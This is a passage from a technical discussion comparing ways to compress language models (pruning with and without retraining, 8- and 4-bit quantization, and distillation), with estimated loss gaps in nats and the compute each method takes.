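The range in the second row comes from two formulas, the corrected Chinchilla formula and the one Busbridge and colleagues fitted. The figure of 1.4 nats comes from Sengupta and colleagues' language modelling results after fine-tuning on 1,000 short samples. It averages over very different models and pruning methods, so it indicates only that brief fine-tuning is far from enough when this much of the model is removed.

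The estimate for pruning with proper retraining is the least certain. No formula reliably covers a 50% cut, so the range is based on half-size models trained from scratch. After 1 billion tokens, such a model would be about 0.6 nats above the original, and a pruned model should do better because it starts with useful weights. It is unlikely to get closer than 0.08 nats, the result of a full training run at that size. If a pruned model ends up more than 0.6 nats above the original, keeping the old weights did not help.

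Quantization is the obvious choice when memory is the constraint. Going to 8 bits halves the memory with almost no damage, and going to 4 bits usually halves it again with modest damage. Cheng and colleagues' comparison under fixed storage limits supports this for mathematics and code, where no other method beat the best quantized model by more than 0.047 nats. For question answering, a smaller distilled model had the lowest loss in nearly every case, although it did not always give more correct answers.

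A developer who needs fewer operations per token has to make the network itself smaller. The method that takes the least compute to try is pruning the network and then retraining it with the original as teacher. Retraining on a billion tokens takes about 2.5% of the original training compute, and continuing the run shows whether the loss is still falling fast enough to justify more training. If the half-size model has to match the original exactly, ordinary training on more text takes less compute than distilling from the original. In this example, distillation still leaves a gap of 0.04 nats after 84 billion tokens.
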